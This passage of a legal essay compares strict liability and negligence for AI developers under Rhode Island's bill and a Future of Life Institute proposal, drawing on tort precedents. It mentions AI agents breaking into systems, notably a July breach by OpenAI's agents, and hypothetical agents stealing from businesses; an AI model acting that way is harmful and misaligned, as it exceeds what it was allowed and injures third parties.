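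The minimum harm in the Future of Life Institute's bill may cause courts more trouble than the computing threshold. It can be met by harm from a single event or over any 12-month period. If separate deaths can be added together, a family's right to sue without proving fault could depend on how many other deaths the same chatbot caused. Families would have to prove negligence unless there were 100 deaths within 12 months, in which case strict liability would apply to all of them. A court would therefore have to decide whether the chatbot caused each of the 100 deaths before it knew which rule applied to any of them.

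### Judging the machine's conduct

Rhode Island's bill reintroduces fault most openly, because the victim must prove that the model did something a person would be liable for. Many torts depend on what the defendant intended, so the bill also covers the model's state of mind. As Weil explains, if jurors would infer that a person who acted as the model did had the relevant state of mind, they presume the same about the model, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

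Jurors can judge an agent's fraud much as they judge a person's. To judge negligence, however, they have to decide how a careful person would have done the agent's job. That is manageable for work people already do, such as driving, bookkeeping or answering customers, but much harder for work no person does, such as coordinating 700 agents at once or reading a million lines of code in an afternoon.

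The bill also gives the developer two defenses. One applies if the developer proves that the model met the standard of care for people who perform the same function. This is odd, because a model whose conduct counts as negligence has already fallen below that standard. The defense could matter when the accusation is a crime or an intentional tort, but taking care isn't usually a defense to an offense such as theft. The other defense covers a "capabilities failure," in which a model only performs worse than its user expected. If an agent repairs a shop's website badly but without deceiving anyone, for example, the shop's suppliers can't sue the developer for the orders they lose.

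Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, saying that the bill concerns harm "that the user never intended." The text also requires that the user could not reasonably have anticipated the conduct. In the July breach, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Read literally, the bill would make the company strictly liable only if it could not reasonably have foreseen what its agents did. To win under the bill, Hugging Face would have to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable, which is the opposite of what it would have to argue in a negligence claim. A court could avoid this by deciding that "user" means somebody other than the developer, but the bill doesn't define the word.

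### When somebody else misuses the model

Rhode Island's bill excludes almost all misuse from strict liability, because people who misuse a model, such as thieves, usually intend the harm. A legislature might want this exclusion because of cases like the earlier one of the beginner who uses a model's programming lessons to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan adds the case of a model that makes sending email more efficient and so helps a criminal distribute malware. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to make the developer pay in either case, however the rule was worded.

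Courts have treated gun sellers similarly. The *Restatement (Third)*'s comments attribute the danger to a gun's improper use, not its sale, and Oregon's supreme court held in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985) that the danger must come from the activity itself. The requirement that a high risk remain when all actors take reasonable care leads to the same result. Someone who robs a cryptocurrency wallet isn't taking reasonable care, so the risk of such robberies doesn't count.

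Courts might treat stolen weights differently. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into a store of explosives in Alaska and set it off to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The state's supreme court held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable, but only after deciding that the thieves' act was not extraordinary enough to excuse them. A court would have to decide the same question if a foreign government stole a model and used it to attack a power grid. Negligence law can also cover such thefts. Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that a laboratory holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people.

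Unlike Rhode Island's bill, the Future of Life Institute's covers misuse, provided the result is a catastrophe. The harms it is meant for include helping someone develop a biological weapon. A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for five years for catastrophic harm from any later version of the model, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Jurors would therefore have to decide, knowing that a catastrophe had happened, what the developer should have expected. They would not have to decide whether publishing the weights was worth the risk, which is the harder part of a negligence case.

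Courts must also decide who is liable when a business adapts a model for its customers and makes a mistake. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks no court would hold the original developer liable unless it had reason to distrust the university. California's supreme court reasoned similarly in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), refusing to hold makers of non-defective components liable for other companies' products. Under Rhode Island's bill, the developer would be liable only if the university could not have anticipated the error. Under the Institute's bill, the developer would be liable for a catastrophic mistake by the university, though victims could still sue the university for negligence. The Institute's rule is easier to apply, but Rhode Island's puts more pressure on whoever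 made the mistake.

The scope of the SAFE AI Act draft depends on whose intentions "unintended" refers to. If it refers to the developer's, a criminal's worm could fall within the rule, because the developer never wanted it. If it refers to the model user's, the worm falls outside the rule and the July breach falls within it.

### Proving what the model caused

Strict liability removes one difficult part of causation. Under negligence, a victim has to link the injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital had given Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. The government admitted that the dose was negligent, but her husband still had to show that the excess dose, and not just the drug, had killed her. Under strict liability for the drug, showing that the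 drug killed her would have been enough to prove causation. Similarly, someone injured by a chatbot's bad advice would not have to prove that another month of testing would have prevented the injury.

Weil relies on this point, but Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz*, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it made a kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could conclude that the negligence caused it. Many courts also presume that a person who received no warning would have followed one. In a 1962 case, a shipowner had to pay in full for the death of a sailor who fell overboard because the captain did not attempt a rescue, even though the sailor had been missing for more than five hours and might already have been dead.

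Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability could leave some victims worse off. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that a criminal could not have attacked a hospital without help from a certain model. A judge who has heard that the developer ignored its own warnings may let the jury decide anyway. Under strict liability, a judge who regards the developer's care as irrelevant has less reason to do so and may dismiss the suit. Or the developer's fault may still influence the judge, who doesn't admit it, so nobody argues about it openly.

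Ramakrishnan admits that the prediction of more dismissals is speculative, and his example of asbestos is some evidence against it. Courts greatly relaxed the proof of causation for people with cancer who could not say which manufacturer's fibers had caused it, and many of those people were suing under strict products liability. But plaintiffs had also shown that several manufacturers knew of the danger and hid it, so the asbestos cases support Ramakrishnan's suspicion that judges take account of fault under either rule. Neither he nor his opponents have a measure of how often judges do this.

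A court must also decide whether the injury resulted from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting at a logging operation in Washington frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. The state's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying rock and damaging vibrations, not for its effect on mink. If a judge ruled that a model was abnormally dangerous because of its skill at hacking, the family of a patient who took a fatal dose on its advice would probably have to prove negligence. Such rulings would lead to arguments about which dangers they covered.

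### Shared blame and punishment

The jury may also have to consider the developer's care after finding the developer liable. Most states reduce a victim's award when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the injury, and the *Restatement (Third)* applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Suppose a hospital ignores security updates for a year, an AI agent breaks in, and the hospital sues the developer. The jury has to assign each side a percentage of the responsibility, which is hard to do without forming some view of how careful the developer was. The Future of Life Institute would divide responsibility among several developers by how much each contributed to the harm, which avoids the word "fault" but gives jurors little to measure.

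Courts must still examine a developer's conduct when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, because the plaintiff has to prove something like recklessness whatever the liability rule. Ramakrishnan expects evidence of bad conduct to raise awards for pain and suffering too, even though these are supposed to reflect only the victim's injury. Developers would settle cases with both possibilities in mind. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback, because the remaining damages can be too small to make companies careful.

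This is a smaller defect in strict liability than it may seem. Recklessness is usually easier to judge than reasonable care because it depends on what people knew and ignored. Jurors wouldn't need to know how the best possible hacking test would work to decide whether OpenAI's staff were reckless to continue after the June 27 alarm. A victim who only wants compensation could avoid the question of recklessness by not seeking punitive damages.

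### One ruling or many verdicts

Strict liability mainly spares courts from having to settle the same question repeatedly. Judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and once a state's highest court has answered that question, every later victim in that state can rely on the answer. A jury's verdict that one company was careless doesn't bind anyone else. Appeals courts can also reconsider in full whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, with arguments from both sides' best experts, whereas they usually defer to a jury's finding on breach.

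Suppose AI agents from several developers steal from 200 small businesses in one state, in separate incidents. Under negligence, each victim has to prove that some precaution by a particular developer would have prevented the theft. Under strict liability, the court decides once whether the activity is subject to that rule, and each victim then has to prove only that the agent committed the theft. Even if that ruling costs as much as ten ordinary trials, the saving would be large if every case went to trial. The actual saving would be smaller, because most victims would settle after the first few verdicts under either rule.

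The ruling may also not last. A judge who found in 2026 that reasonable care could not contain AI agents would have relied on that year's safeguards. Developers would ask for a new hearing when their safeguards improved, and victims would ask for one when a new model defeated those safeguards. Judges in other states would reach their own conclusions.

The amount of work strict liability saves courts also depends on there being many similar accidents, which the proposals don't always cover. Harmful chatbot advice may injure a great many people, but most of them are users, whom Rhode Island's bill excludes, and their injuries fall far below the Future of Life Institute's threshold unless courts can add them together. A catastrophe large enough for the Institute's bill might happen only once, so a single ruling would replace a single finding of breach. Strict liability would save courts the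 most work on mid-sized accidents that hurt strangers, such as thefts and break-ins by AI agents, and Rhode Island's bill comes closest to covering them.
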